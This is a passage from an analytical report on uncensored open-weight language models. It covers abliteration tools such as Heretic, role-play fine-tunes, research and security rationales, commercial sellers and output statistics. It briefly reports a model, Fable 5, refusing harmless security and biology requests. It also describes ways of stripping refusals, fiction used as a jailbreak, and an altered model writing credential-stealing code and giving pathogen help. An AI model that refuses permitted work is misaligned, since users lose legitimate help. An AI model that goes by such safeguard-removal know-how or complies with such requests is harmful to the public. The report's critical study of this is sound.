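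Despite these doubts, R1 1776 is a counterexample to arguments on both sides. Perplexity addressed the model's refusals about Tiananmen without setting out to remove the others, so producers who remove every refusal can't justify it by pointing to Tiananmen. Critics who treat all uncensored models as dangerous have to explain what is dangerous about a model that discusses Chinese history.

### Alignment methods as tools for censors

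In August 2026 Ball and Hackemann published a paper subtitled "The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit". They write as alignment researchers and do not produce uncensored models themselves. They warn that the methods for making a model refuse requests for bomb instructions will work equally well for questions about history or political opinion.

According to the paper, developers can control a model by filtering its training data, adjusting it after training, or adding instructions and filters while it is running. The paper gives an example of each method being used for political ends. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. In the United States, Elon Musk publicly promised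 to "fix" answers from his company's model, Grok, that he disagreed with. The resulting changes, apparently made through its system prompt, also led Grok to produce antisemitic replies and praise of Hitler.

An experiment in *R1dacted* shows that a developer needs little data to censor a model at the adjustment stage. Naseh and colleagues trained a small Alibaba model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus a few of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With 30 such answers, the model censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. It also began to censor other sensitive topics that weren't in the added answers. Its scores on mathematics and science tests barely fell, so users could not have detected the censorship from them.

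Ball and Hackemann call alignment misuse when it violates internationally recognised human rights, including access to information, or when it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see nor challenge the decision. The political omissions in Chinese models meet the first criterion, while a refusal to explain a nerve agent meets neither. Hartford's remark that refusals protect a company's reputation raises a harder case, because a refusal meant only to avoid bad press might meet the second.

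Ball and Hackemann also describe a libertarian view that they don't share. People can write extremist pamphlets in Microsoft Word, and nobody expects Microsoft to inspect each document. On this view, jailbreaks are a kind of "freedom insurance", like the software that lets people in repressive countries reach blocked websites. They reply that alignment is still necessary, citing suicides after conversations with poorly aligned chatbots, help for criminals and terrorists, and the greater damage that more independent systems could do. Word doesn't write the pamphlet, so this comparison has the same weakness as the knife comparison.

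Ball and Hackemann's argument gives uncensored models a limited justification. If developers can install political censorship cheaply and invisibly, outsiders benefit from being able to inspect and alter a model's weights, as Rager's team and Perplexity did. This is a better argument for open weights than for removing all refusals, and Ball and Hackemann don't include uncensored models among their remedies.

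Removing refusals also cannot recover knowledge that a developer filtered out of the training data. Safety researchers are trying filtering out material on biological weapons, and early results suggest that this reduces harmful answers. Chinese companies use similar filters on politics. Ball and Hackemann cite evidence that even Western models give censored answers to prompts in Simplified Chinese, because so much of the available Chinese text has already passed through government controls. An abliterated copy of such a model would answer questions about Tiananmen, but only with the information left in its training data.

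## Role-play, fiction and adult content

Hartford's remaining argument for uncensored models concerns fiction. In role-play, a user gives the model a character card, a short description of a character's personality and situation, and then the user and the model take turns writing the story. If the character is a kidnapper and the user writes a line in which the hostage begs for water, the model should reply as the kidnapper. If it refuses, the user gets an assistant's apology instead, and the scene stops. A novelist who asks a model to continue a chapter about a murder can run into the same problem.

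A model can also spoil a dark scene without refusing. It may write a kidnapper's lines and then have him apologise two replies later, or steer every chapter towards a reconciliation. People who make role-play models call this fault "positivity", and many work on it as much as on refusals.

### Hartford's argument about novels

Hartford points out that a novel's characters may be "downright evil" and commit rape, torture and murder, as in *Game of Thrones*. He complains that many aligned models refuse to help write such things. He also calls erotic role-play a "legitimate, fair, and legal use for a model", whatever other people think of it. He argues that because people may lawfully write and read this material, they need models that will help them.

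The claim about the law is correct for most fiction about adults. Novelists can legally describe crimes, and erotic stories about adults are legal in most democracies, though some other countries ban them.

The claim that aligned models refuse to write some stories is harder to assess. Hartford was describing models from early 2023 and gives no count of refused stories. The compliance tests by Sokhansanj and by Lin and colleagues don't settle the matter for later models, because the tests consisted mainly of direct requests for harmful material. A model that refuses to draft a letter to defraud a pensioner may still write a convincing swindler in a novel.

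Even if both claims are right, they justify only a model that writes lawful fiction, while Hartford's method removes refusals on every subject. A story about a poisoner needs a believable character and some suspense but not the correct dose, so a model could write the story and still refuse to give a recipe for the poison.

People also use stories as jailbreaks. If a model answers anything asked in a character's voice, a user can get a dangerous recipe by asking for it through a fictional chemist. If developers train the model to refuse such requests, it will also refuse some honest novelists. This trade-off, which Hartford doesn't discuss, is probably the best explanation for the refusals he objects to.

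### Real people and children

Hartford's essay doesn't mention sexual content about real people or about children, and his argument is much weaker for both.

The legality of sexual writing about a real person often depends on what the user does with it. In many countries a private story about a celebrity breaks no law, but sending it to her may be harassment, and presenting it as fact may be defamation. There is also a moral difference, because a story about a classmate can humiliate a real person, so a defence based on characters being invented doesn't cover it. A model usually can't tell whether a name in a prompt belongs to an invented person or to the user's colleague. Refusing every request that contains a real name would also block satire and historical novels, so developers have no simple rule to apply.

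The claim of legality is false in some countries for sexual content about children. Canada's criminal law, for example, covers some written material, including stories about invented children. The literary defence also applies to only one of Hartford's two examples. Many serious novels have depicted child abuse to show what it does to people, but erotic role-play is meant to arouse the user.

The common methods of removing refusals are not selective. Uncensored models answered most of the child-abuse requests in Lin and colleagues' 2025 tests, and abliterating a model to get darker fiction tends to remove its other refusals as well. Fine-tuning allows more control, because the producer selects the training examples and could include refusals on chosen subjects.

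However, harmful role-play doesn't depend on altered weights. *Character Flaws*, a report by Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, examines communities that create harmful character chatbots. The analysts collected the 20,000 posts with the most engagement from August 2024 to January 2025 in each of eight Reddit forums. Some of these forums are about platforms where people build characters, so their users needn't have downloaded a model. Because the analysts looked specifically for harmful characters, their material can show that such communities exist but not what share of all role-play is harmful.

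### What role-play creators say their models are for

Drummer, a software engineer whose account is TheDrummer, explains his reasons most fully. On the card for his model Cydonia 24B v4.3, he writes that he began tuning models in mid-2024 to improve their literary abilities. His stated reasons are exploring how AI works, learning new skills, making something of value to others, and fun. He believes companies optimise their models for non-creative uses and leave a gap for entertainment. His main goal is to serve people with creative uses, along with other uses that "require no alignment".

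That last phrase could cover almost anything, but the rest of the card is mostly about writing. Drummer sorts the qualities he looks for into creativity, intelligence and "(Dis)alignment". Under the last of these, he asks whether the model refuses, whether it leans towards corporate, religious or political beliefs, and whether its language shows "forced positivity". He also asks whether it knows ethics and can still moralise about difficult themes, which makes sense for fiction because a story about a murder needs somebody to understand that murder is wrong.

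Drummer defends this by arguing that a model limited to positive language has a limited imagination, just as an innocent person can't imagine murder. This probably overstates what safety training does. Abliteration gets a model to answer without teaching it anything new, so the model must have kept what it learned about murder. But Drummer could fairly reply that readers see only what a model writes, and a model that has learned to prefer cheerful endings will write few grim ones.

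TheDrummer's release notes are better evidence of his priorities than his philosophy is. For version 4.3, he warns that the model "Might refuse/be more positive" and says twice that its role-play is much better. A creator who mainly wanted to remove refusals would probably not accept that trade-off. The notes for an earlier version, *Cydonia 24B v2.1*, show the same interests, describing further tuning to improve prose, encourage creativity and reduce positivity.

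On the card for *Impish_LLAMA_3B*, SicariusSicariiStuff gives a lighthearted account of the model's origin, a short exchange in which one person wants good role-play models that run on phones and another tells them to make one. The card lists the intended use as "Role-Play, General tasks". Part of the training was meant to remove "GPTisms", the stock phrases that ChatGPT tends to use. The creator rates the model 5.5 out of 10 for censorship, where 10 means completely uncensored, but doesn't explain the number. The rating is modest for an account that 10a Labs lists among the leading producers of uncensored models.

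Other models from the same account are built to portray villains. The hosting company Featherless's summary of *Impish_Nemo_12B* praises characters that show "insinuation, and manipulation". These traits would be serious faults in a chatbot that gives advice, but a well-written schemer in a story needs to be able to manipulate people.

DavidAU leans towards horror. *Grand Horror 16.5B+ Horror and Fiction Generation* describes DavidAU's collection of adult, horror and fiction models as suited to "all genres of fiction", and promises "Uncompromising, hardcore horror" from one of them. One model in the collection had 52,500 downloads, while others had between 1,540 and 10,500. *L3 V2 Stheno Maid Blackroot Grand HORROR 17B GLM4.7 Thinking UNCENSORED*, a DavidAU model card copied by the hosting company FriendliAI, opens with a warning about graphic horror and extreme swearing, but the warning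 doesn't restrict what users may request. The card then advertises the model's prose with a sample passage about the silence in an inn before the first scream.

None of these creators promises the limitless model that Hartford's toaster comparison suggests. But the limits they describe, such as occasional refusals by Drummer's models, are leftovers that they tolerate or measure. The *Impish_LLAMA_3B* card has no rule about real people or children.

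### Tuning for prose and removing refusals

Better fiction and fewer refusals are separate results. In December 2025 DavidAU published a version of Gemma The Writer, a model for creative writing, that had been altered with Heretic. Featherless' *Gemma The Writer 9B HERETIC Uncensored Abliterated* (2025) reports that the original refused 98 of 100 test prompts and the altered version refused 10. DavidAU also altered Rocinante X with Heretic, and its refusals fell from 87 to 9, according to Featherless' *Rocinante X 12B v1 Heretic Uncensored* (2026).

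A model marketed for its writing still refused almost everything in the test. The prompts were probably plain harmful requests, since Heretic's users want to measure how models respond to those. A model may refuse such requests and still write good horror. The figures come from the hosting company's summaries, which presumably repeat the creator's own tests.

The altered versions are not automatically better at dark fiction, either. According to the same summaries, both still need explicit instructions before they produce graphic content. Featherless also reports a KL divergence of 0.24 for Gemma The Writer and 0.15 for Rocinante X. KL divergence measures how far the altered model's word probabilities have moved from the original's, with zero meaning no change. Featherless takes these values as signs of minimal damage, but they don't measure whether readers would enjoy the stories.

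SicariusSicariiStuff also keeps the two jobs separate. In January 2026 the account published an abliterated version of the phone-sized model, which Featherless' *Impish LLAMA 3B Abliterated* (2026) recommends for general tasks and role-play "where very low censorship is desired". Users can choose between the original, with its 5.5, and the abliterated version.

These examples suggest a rough way to sort creators. Drummer tunes for prose and character, and accepts some refusals if the writing improves. MuXodious publishes Heretic releases almost daily and is unlikely to have worked on their prose, so removing refusals looks like the purpose. DavidAU and SicariusSicariiStuff do both kinds of work, sometimes on the same model. The fiction motive explains their tuning well but their abliteration only in part, because although refusals do interrupt stories, a horror writer has little use for a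 model that complies with 90 out of 100 plain harmful requests.

### Pygmalion

Role-play models predate the trend of removing refusals. *Introducing Pygmalion-2*, a forum post, describes Pygmalion-6B as a well-known model for lewd role-play before Meta released LLaMA in early 2023. The group behind it, PygmalionAI, then built models with 7 billion and 13 billion weights on LLaMA, and the post calls the smaller one underwhelming. Pygmalion-2, built on Llama 2, appeared in September 2023, according to Featherless' *pygmalion 2 13b* (2023).

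The group's stated purpose hardly changed. The model cards for *pygmalion 7b* and *Pygmalion 13B* both give the intended use as fictional conversation for entertainment and put everything else "out of scope". The card for PygmalionAI's *Pygmalion-2 13B* changes "conversation" to "writing". That model's training data included material from role-play forums, and a company called SpicyChat sponsored the work. PygmalionAI says it did not tune the model to be "safe and harmless" because it is meant for fiction. By this report's definition, the LLaMA-based Pygmalion models do not count as uncensored, because Meta had given the original LLaMA no safety training, so there were no refusals to remove.

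Criminals have used Pygmalion, but on a small scale. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) used data from 2023 to examine malicious applications built on language models, including 14 services for sale on underground markets and 198 projects that anyone could open on two chatbot-hosting sites. Pygmalion-13B powered two of the 198 projects, both on FlowGPT, which let people build chatbots with the model and gave them no explicit rules for using it. Another 174 projects ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, mostly with jailbreak prompts. The researchers identified the model behind seven of the services for sale, and none of them used Pygmalion.

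Pygmalion-13B was also a poor tool for crime. In the researchers' tests, two older OpenAI models were better at writing malicious code and phishing material. This suggests that training a model to play villains doesn't give it the technical skills for crime. Today's role-play models start from much more capable originals, though, so the comparison may be less reassuring now. The model was used in the two projects even though its card described such uses as "out of scope".

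### Evidence of demand

To gauge demand, 10a Labs searched GitHub for public projects that use uncensored models. Of the 1,643 it found, it classed 76 as adult role-play and 16 as adult storytelling, together 5.6% of the total. These 92 projects average 3.7 stars, the bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects they like, compared with about seven across all 1,643. The most popular of the 92, a chatbot built on a model tuned for explicit content, has 81 stars, nearly a quarter of the group's total.

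10a Labs describes this as a scattered collection of small personal projects, and the star counts support that. But star counts are a poor guide to how many people use uncensored models for role-play, because someone who downloads a model and opens it in a ready-made chat program leaves no project on GitHub. 10a Labs acknowledges that it did not capture private repositories, self-hosted models or direct downloads. Its category of general uncensored chatbots, 37% of the projects, may also include many that people use for role-play.

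The testers Drummer quotes on his card appear to use models in this private way. They describe loading character cards, running group chats with three characters at once, and "swiping" (discarding a reply and asking for another). Cydonia v4.3 had 4,087 downloads in a month and 31 quantized versions, but that activity may leave no trace on GitHub. Lee and colleagues also found forum members who wanted uncensored models for horror stories and erotic role-play, and who defended erotic role-play as safer than conventional pornography.

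On the model hub, uploaders had tagged about 30% of the models in Lin and colleagues' 2025 survey for adult role-play, compared with 5.6% on GitHub. Copies inflate the hub's share, but one would expect a gap like this if many people role-play with these models and few of them write software for it. People also have more reason to keep erotic chats off a public profile than to hide a coding tool.

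## Research, security testing and money

Uploaders who don't mention fiction often say their models are "for research". Some people do alter a model to study it, for example to learn how refusal works inside it. Others do security work, such as testing a company's email filter against phishing messages that an ordinary model declines to write. But "for research only" can also be a disclaimer, and it may come from a licence. Meta released the original LLaMA in 2023 for non-commercial research, so anyone who built on it had a legal reason to repeat the phrase.

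Studying a model can require removing its refusals. A developer who wants to know how much a model could help a criminal learns little from a copy that refuses to answer, because the refusals hide what the model is able to do. People who use models to simulate human behaviour, or who look for prejudices learned in training, can run into the same problem.

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published tests of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Stokel-Walker reports that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits (code that uses a flaw to break into a system) for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request after the researchers removed its safety restrictions. They used abliteration and other techniques, according to *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘* (Wright,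 2026). Anthropic concluded that governments and others would probably use such models to cause harm. It has an interest in that conclusion because it sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, though the tests measured specific outcomes.

Tests like these require an altered copy of the model, but nobody has to publish it. The research motive therefore explains making an uncensored model better than it explains uploading one. Uploaders can argue that other researchers need the same copy to check the results, but that argument is weaker now than it was in 2023, because a free program can now abliterate many models in minutes.

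Publication does help research that compares modified versions of a model. Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 12B Unified* examined one of Google's models and twelve versions whose makers claimed to have removed its safety training. The author ran all 13 through the same tests, which covered changes to the weights, shifts in word probabilities, 13 standard measures of ability and 400 harmful requests. A language model judged all 5,200 replies to those requests. The top-ranked version scored 89.8%. The author could not have made this comparison if the makers had kept their models private, but the ranking is just as useful to someone who only wants the most compliant version.

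### Signs of a research purpose

Outsiders can't observe a creator's intentions, but they can check for things that people doing research usually leave behind:

- The creator says what they wanted to find out. "Does removing refusals make a model worse at mathematics?" is a question, and "unrestricted research model" isn't.
- The creator publishes test results, including unflattering ones. A low refusal rate on its own proves little, because it also works as an advertisement.
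- The creator describes the method well enough for someone else to judge it.
- The creator limits who can get the altered model, or explains why that isn't necessary.

These signs can mislead. Heretic measures refusals as it searches for an edit, so someone who runs it out of curiosity gets figures that look like study results. A student who abliterates a model to learn how it works may never write anything down. Controlled access is probably the strongest sign, because it reduces the downloads and attention a creator gets.

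In a 2024 paper, Arditi and colleagues studied what inside a model makes it refuse requests. The paper put no limit on who could use its method and results, and toolmakers soon used them.

The online catalogue of abliterated models, which has more than 15,000 entries, is a less clear case. Its operators describe it as a research platform and argue that comparing thousands of altered copies can show what refusals were doing in the original models. That is a real question, and they explain how they calculate their figures. But the statistics they advertise describe the market, such as how quickly producers react to a new release and how much of the output comes from a few of them. Learning what refusals do would require testing how the models behave. The operators publish no models on their own Hugging Face page, but the catalogue lists other people's files, so it can also serve as a directory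 for anyone who wants an uncensored model.

If a model card has none of these signs, "for research only" is best treated as a disclaimer. The uploader can't enforce it, and it fits the rules of a hub that judges models partly by what they are designed for.

#### Arditi's own view

In a passage about whether hubs should host abliterated models, Stokel-Walker quotes Andrew Arditi, the first author of the 2024 paper, as saying, "I honestly feel a bit torn." There are good reasons to feel torn. Developers needed to know how easily someone could remove refusals, or they would overestimate their own safety training, but producers used the same finding to publish thousands of altered models. Producers can cite the paper as evidence that the method works, but they can't claim that its first author is sure they should publish the results.

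### The argument from defence

In security work, red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The security argument for uncensored models is that criminals already have models that don't refuse. Defenders, the argument goes, need them too, because they must reproduce what criminals do to prepare for it, and standard models decline to help with that.

Devon is a co-founder of Abliteration.ai, a Palo Alto company that sells access to such models. Devon wants defenders to "move as fast as possible" by modelling bad actors, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, which summarises a September 2026 TechCrunch report.

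Standard models refuse some legitimate work. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers complained that it declined harmless requests about cybersecurity and biology, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. It is less certain that defenders therefore need an uncensored model. SC Media reports that some security firms find these models useful for advanced red teaming, while others, which have the skill to adapt a model themselves, prefer to fine-tune existing ones.

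Whether a company needs an uncensored model also depends on the task. A company that wants to find and repair flaws in its own software should use the most capable model it can get, and the most capable models are closed. According to NPR, security researchers think companies using closed models this way may still be ahead of attackers using open ones. Other tasks require a company to imitate an attacker. To train a filter that recognises fraud, for example, it needs thousands of fraudulent messages, and a model that won't write them is no use, however capable.

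There is some evidence of demand for security tools. 10a Labs found that 257 of the GitHub projects that use uncensored models, or 16%, were security tools. This count does not show how many of the tools belong to defenders. 10a Labs classed 25% of all the projects as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, with no category for plainly legitimate ones.

The claim that criminals already have these models is a good defence of security staff who use them, but it isn't a reason to publish another. If criminals have the models because anyone can download them, defenders have them too. A new release has to offer defenders something they lack, perhaps a more capable model or one that doesn't need expensive hardware, and criminals will usually want the same thing.

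Events in October 2026 show how similar the two groups' needs can be. Researchers disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that about seven in ten websites rely on, and site owners rushed to repair them. Wright reports that in the same week Abliteration.ai launched a cheaper model for "product owners and defenders". (Wright writes that GLM-5.3 powers this model, but the company's announcement, which Wright quotes, describes it as a version of a DeepSeek model.) An owner who wants to check that a repair worked may need code that attacks the flaw, and someone who wants to break into the site needs the same code. Their requests can be identical, and a model can't tell from the wording which of them has permission to attack the site.

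Critics of open release also object that nobody can undo it. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy, argues that people can probably remove the guardrails from any open-weight model, so releasing one could be catastrophically irreversible. This criticism applies first to the companies that release the weights.

### Controlled access at Abliteration.ai

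Defenders of the security argument can reply that somebody could give these models to security professionals and keep them from criminals. Abliteration.ai is well placed to try. It abliterated GLM-5.3 itself but, according to famesystems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026), it sells access to the model on its own systems and doesn't offer the altered weights for download. It can therefore cut off a customer, whereas a producer on a hub can't control copies that people have already downloaded.

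So far, the company has made little use of that control. SC Media reports that the company has not introduced robust identity checks. Its home page, *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*, offers a free trial and advertises "zero retention by default", meaning the company doesn't keep what customers send and receive. This protects a security firm that doesn't want to expose its clients' weaknesses, but it also leaves the company with little evidence if a customer turns out to be a criminal.

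Abliteration.ai sets some limits. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that its models won't generate text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm, and SC Media reports that the company is working on preventing violence. Since the company can block some subjects, the ones it still allows reflect its own choices. According to Wright, TechCrunch's reporters got the model to write code that steals passwords from the Chrome browser and to help with cultivating a dangerous pathogen. Although a red team might have a use for the password-stealing code, few security testers need help with pathogens.

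The customer sets most of the other controls. The company sells a "Policy Gateway", in which the customer writes rules about what the model may do. The gateway then allows, refuses, rewrites, redacts or escalates each request and sends a record to the customer's own logs. In the home page's examples, it refuses to help someone harass a colleague, but allows a request for attack code because the request matches a rule for authorised security work. A hospital or bank could use this to control what its staff and clients do with the model. It offers no protection against a customer with bad intentions, since the customer writes the rules.

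The company also advertises to people other than defenders. Its home page addresses red teams, researchers, defence and government users, and staff who deal with abuse on online platforms. But the search keywords in the page's code include "no filter ai", "unrestricted ai chat" and "claude refused prompt alternative", which anyone might type, not only a frustrated researcher. The examples on the page also do little to show a need for an uncensored model. One asks for an explanation of SQL injection, a well-known database attack that most mainstream models will probably explain. Another asks for 10,000 customer-service conversations about refunds and billing.

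Abliteration.ai sells to researchers but, by the signs of research listed above, isn't doing research itself. It names its technique and claims that the edit leaves GLM-5.3's reasoning and coding ability unchanged, but it would need published before-and-after tests to support that claim.

Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert cited by SC Media, compares abliterated models to "sociopaths" and predicts that people will use them for harm. Gizmodo reports that Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, told his audience to expect a "grey market" of companies reselling jailbroken versions of other developers' models. His prediction is already partly true, since Abliteration.ai and Venice.ai both sell access to altered models. Neither company is obviously breaking a rule, because no federal policy in the United States requires developers to build in safeguards, and the government's voluntary checks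 on new models exempt open ones.

#### The case against identity checks

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* against "know your customer" rules for AI. These would require companies to find out who their customers are and what they are doing, as banks must. Cato doubts that regulators could separate risky security work from routine work, and expects them to err on the side of covering both. Firms might then avoid security work altogether, leaving fewer people studying how to defend systems. Cato would first try heavier penalties, better-funded enforcement and support for good security practice.

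Cato accepts that identity checks may make sense in limited cases, such as early access to the most advanced systems. Selling a model that will carry out attacks on request is a similarly limited case. Checking buyers' identities is easier to defend than checking everyone who uses a chatbot, and it addresses most of Cato's worry about routine work, since firms doing that work could still use an ordinary provider.

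The Combating Terrorism Center recommends obligations for inference providers, the companies that run models for others. These rules wouldn't affect people who download an uncensored model and run it themselves. But the largest open-weight models are too big for ordinary computers, so many people who want an uncensored version of one have to rent access from a provider.

### Uploaders who advertise attacks

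Several producers on Hugging Face market their models for offensive cybersecurity and make them available to almost anyone. Stokel-Walker found versions of at least two leading open-weight models described this way. Security professionals ordinarily use "offensive security" to mean authorised attack testing, so the phrase alone isn't evidence of criminal intent. But the creators who claimed to have tested their model by generating ransomware also listed keyloggers, which secretly record what a person types, and tools for brute-force attacks.

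Professional red teams sometimes need such tools, but they normally work under a contract that specifies which systems they may attack. These uploaders ask for nothing equivalent. One producer requires users to accept conditions before downloading, which doesn't prove that they have permission to attack anything. The claimed tests don't indicate research either, because they cover only whether the model will write malware. A criminal would want to know that, but a defender would also want to know which existing protections the malware got past.

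Hugging Face removed one model of this kind in October 2026 and left others up. The creators say their models are for security work, and they may well mean it. But the security argument depends on defenders gaining more than attackers do, and a creator who uploads a model for everyone can't ensure that.

### Who pays

People can be paid for work they believe in, so payment doesn't disprove a stated motive. Whether the money or the motive came first is still a useful question.

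In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced grants for open-source AI developers, including Hartford. According to 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI*, the firm paid for the computing he needed to finish Dolphin, his open version of a Microsoft model called Orca. The firm said the grants would let developers work "without the pressure to generate financial returns", and it took no stake in return. It did not disclose the amounts.

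Hartford told 404 Media that the firm had no control over the project. Its one condition was that it could decide whether he should thank it in the model card and the release announcement. So a thank-you in a model card may be part of an agreement, and a model without one may still have been funded. The firm also planned a dinner for the recipients, hoping it would lead to some startup ideas. The firm says it believes that AI can save the world and needs open-source development, and as a venture capital firm it also has an obvious interest in meeting talented developers early.

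The grant can't explain why Hartford began removing refusals, because he had published his essay on the subject in May 2023 and released uncensored versions of WizardLM before the firm announced its support. But it probably explains how he could take on a larger project, since fine-tuning was expensive for one person. The firm gave the cost of computing as a reason for the grants.

He also described his purpose to 404 Media in a way that suited paying customers better than his essay did. "I do not oppose alignment," he said, adding that it should be up to whoever runs a service, so that Catholic community services, Planned Parenthood and Disney could each have a model with their own values. These are organisations with budgets, whereas the essay had been about a person's own computer.

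The Dolphin model that 404 Media tried still showed some restraint. When the reporter asked it about suicide, it first gave a warning and a helpline number, and described methods only when the reporter insisted. When asked why some races have lower IQs, it replied that scientific evidence didn't support the claim, while an earlier WizardLM model of Hartford's said there was some evidence for it.

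Venice.ai later commissioned a Dolphin model from Hartford, becoming the kind of customer he had in mind. 10a Labs describes this as a company buying work from a producer who started as a hobbyist, and doesn't give the price. Venice, which sells the model, claims that it refuses 2.2% of requests, but that figure means little unless we know what the requests were.

Venice charges by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its general uncensored model costs $0.20 per million tokens of input, and its uncensored role-play model costs $0.50. The difference suggests that role-play customers will pay more, though the two models may also cost different amounts to run. Venice also sells mainstream models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as well as a version of a Z.ai model altered with Heretic, a free tool.

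The Dolphin model that Venice paid for is free on Hugging Face, where other accounts have made 73 repackaged copies. Venice may lose some customers by giving it away, but the model's name includes "Venice", so every copy that keeps the name advertises the company. 10a Labs found 77 GitHub projects that use either this model or Venice's paid service, but doesn't report how many pay. The projects include chatbots, coding assistants, security tools and at least one imitation of WormGPT, the chatbot sold on criminal forums.

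Many people who argue publicly about uncensored models also earn money from the subject. Abliteration.ai gains customers when other companies' models refuse requests. Noam Schwartz, who told NPR that models without guardrails can help with catching criminals and security research, runs Alice, a company that tests models for their developers. 10a Labs is also a security company. These interests are a reason to give more weight to evidence that outsiders can check, such as TechCrunch's requests to Abliteration.ai, than to either side's predictions.

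Money probably doesn't motivate most producers. Most have published only one original, and the models are free to download. Some creators may receive donations, but no published study appears to have counted how many ask for them or how much they get. The two best-documented payments, from Andreessen Horowitz and Venice.ai, both went to Hartford, who was already the best-known producer, so they are little evidence of what others earn.

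## What the uploaders' record shows about skill

Venice.ai paid Eric Hartford for work that took some expertise. According to 10a Labs, he made the company's version of Mistral Small by combining specialised fine-tuning with an edit to the weights. Many uncensored models took much less expertise, because their creators ran a free program that somebody else wrote. An account's Hugging Face page can look much the same in either case, so a long list of models doesn't prove that the owner is an expert.

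Four kinds of work go into these models, and each needs a different skill:

- Inventing a method means working out how refusals arise inside a model and how to suppress them.
- Writing a tool means turning a method into a program that other people can use on many models.
- Running a tool means choosing a model, finding a computer with enough memory, starting the program and checking the result.
- Repackaging means converting a finished model into other formats.

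### Inventors and toolmakers

Very few people appear to have invented a method or written a widely used tool. For abliteration, Arditi and colleagues supplied the method, and FailSpy and Philipp Emanuel Weidmann wrote the best-known tools. None of them is among the leading producers that 10a Labs names. Weidmann was already an established programmer. DonanımHaber reports that he had written Argos, an extension for a Linux desktop, and that his abliteration tool, Heretic, collected more than 43,000 stars on GitHub. Hartford is somewhere between the people who invent methods and those who run them. He used standard training, but he filtered the examples himself and explained to others how he had done it.

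This list is probably incomplete. 10a Labs could not identify the tool behind 38% of originals, and for 21% it found no sign of the technique either. Some of the people who made these roughly 1,320 models may have written their own code and kept it private.

Even so, much of the output depends on one person's program, Heretic. It accounts for about 820 of the roughly 1,520 originals that appeared after its release (54%), and nearly a quarter of all originals published since January 2024. Weidmann stopped work on Heretic in November 2026 without naming a successor and left its users to decide how to continue. Developers often change the internal design of their models, so somebody will have to adapt the program, and how quickly that happens will be a fair test of how many people have the skill.

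### Uploads, persistence and hardware

The owner of MuXodious altered 72 model families in 79 days with Heretic, a program that automates the step that once required knowledge of a model's internals. The owner still needed a supply of new models, a computer that could hold them, and patience. A beginner and an expert who both used Heretic almost every day for that long could leave very similar lists of uploads.

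Hardware also limits what one person can alter. In the 10a Labs data, 41% of repositories hold models with three to eight billion weights, the range that best suits home graphics cards and laptops. Much larger models need a machine that few people own. The *Financial Times* journalists who altered Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes did so without specialised hardware, according to The Insider. That is hard to reconcile with the model's 70 billion weights, which take up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 35 gigabytes at four. The journalists may have rented a machine or worked from a compressed copy.

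Repackaging also takes skill, but mostly in running computers. Someone could run team mradermacher's servers, scripts and request queue without being able to remove a model's refusals. The few accounts that publish about half of all repackaged copies have therefore shown that they can run a large operation, but their upload counts don't show whether they understand how refusals work.

### Before and after Heretic

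FailSpy's library and Labonne's guide had already made abliteration possible for patient amateurs before Heretic made it easier. By 10a Labs' count, about 640 accounts had published uncensored models of their own before Heretic came out, and few of them can have belonged to senior staff at leading AI companies. Noam Schwartz of Alice therefore exaggerated the earlier difficulty when he told NPR that stripping a model's guardrails used to take a senior data scientist at a leading AI company, and that now anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can do it.

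The table shows the number of new models and new producers per month before and after Heretic. The figures for originals come from 10a Labs. The producer figures are the 640 accounts divided by the 22 months before Heretic, and the about 415 that joined later divided by the four and a half months after it.

| Average per month | Before Heretic | After Heretic | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| New originals | 89 | 338 | 3.8 times |
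| New producers | 29 | 92 | 3.2 times |

The figure of 29 is probably too high, because 10a Labs' data begin in January 2024, so an account active since 2023 counts as new when it first appears in 2024. Correcting for this would make the increase larger than 3.2 times. But 29 is an average over 22 months, and more people may have been joining by the autumn of 2025 than in early 2024. 10a Labs doesn't publish a monthly count of producers, so we can't tell how much of the increase had already happened by then.

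Weidmann gave a much higher figure for Heretic's output, probably because he included at least some repackaged copies. The Insider reports that he told the *Financial Times* in 2026 that people had made more than 3,500 models with it and downloaded them over 13 million times. If the pace of early 2026 had continued until May, when the newspaper tested altered models, there would have been about 1,300 originals, or about 4,400 repositories counting both the originals and the usual 2.4 repackaged copies of each.

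He also said he had removed the restrictions from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. That is a good measure of how fast the method can be when the tool's developer uses it, but not of what a newcomer can do.

### Other causes of the rise

The timing is the best evidence that Heretic caused much of the increase. The first Heretic models that 10a Labs found date from November 2025. There were 132 of them that month, 55.5% of all originals, so the November total must have been about 238. The other 106 were not far above the earlier monthly average of 89.

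Output would probably have grown without Heretic, though. Hugging Face (2026) reports that the number of models on the hub nearly doubled in 2025. If a total doubles every year, so does the number added each month. The midpoint of the period after Heretic is about 13 months later than the midpoint of the period before it, so ordinary growth alone would have raised new originals from 89 a month to about 180. Heretic would account for the remaining 160 or so.

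This estimate assumes that the number of uncensored models grows as fast as the number of other models on the hub, including image generators and speech recognisers. November's figure of 106 suggests slower growth, unless many established producers switched to Heretic in its first month. If 106 is the better baseline, Heretic added about 230 originals a month. By these two estimates, Heretic accounted for between half and two-thirds of the output after its release.

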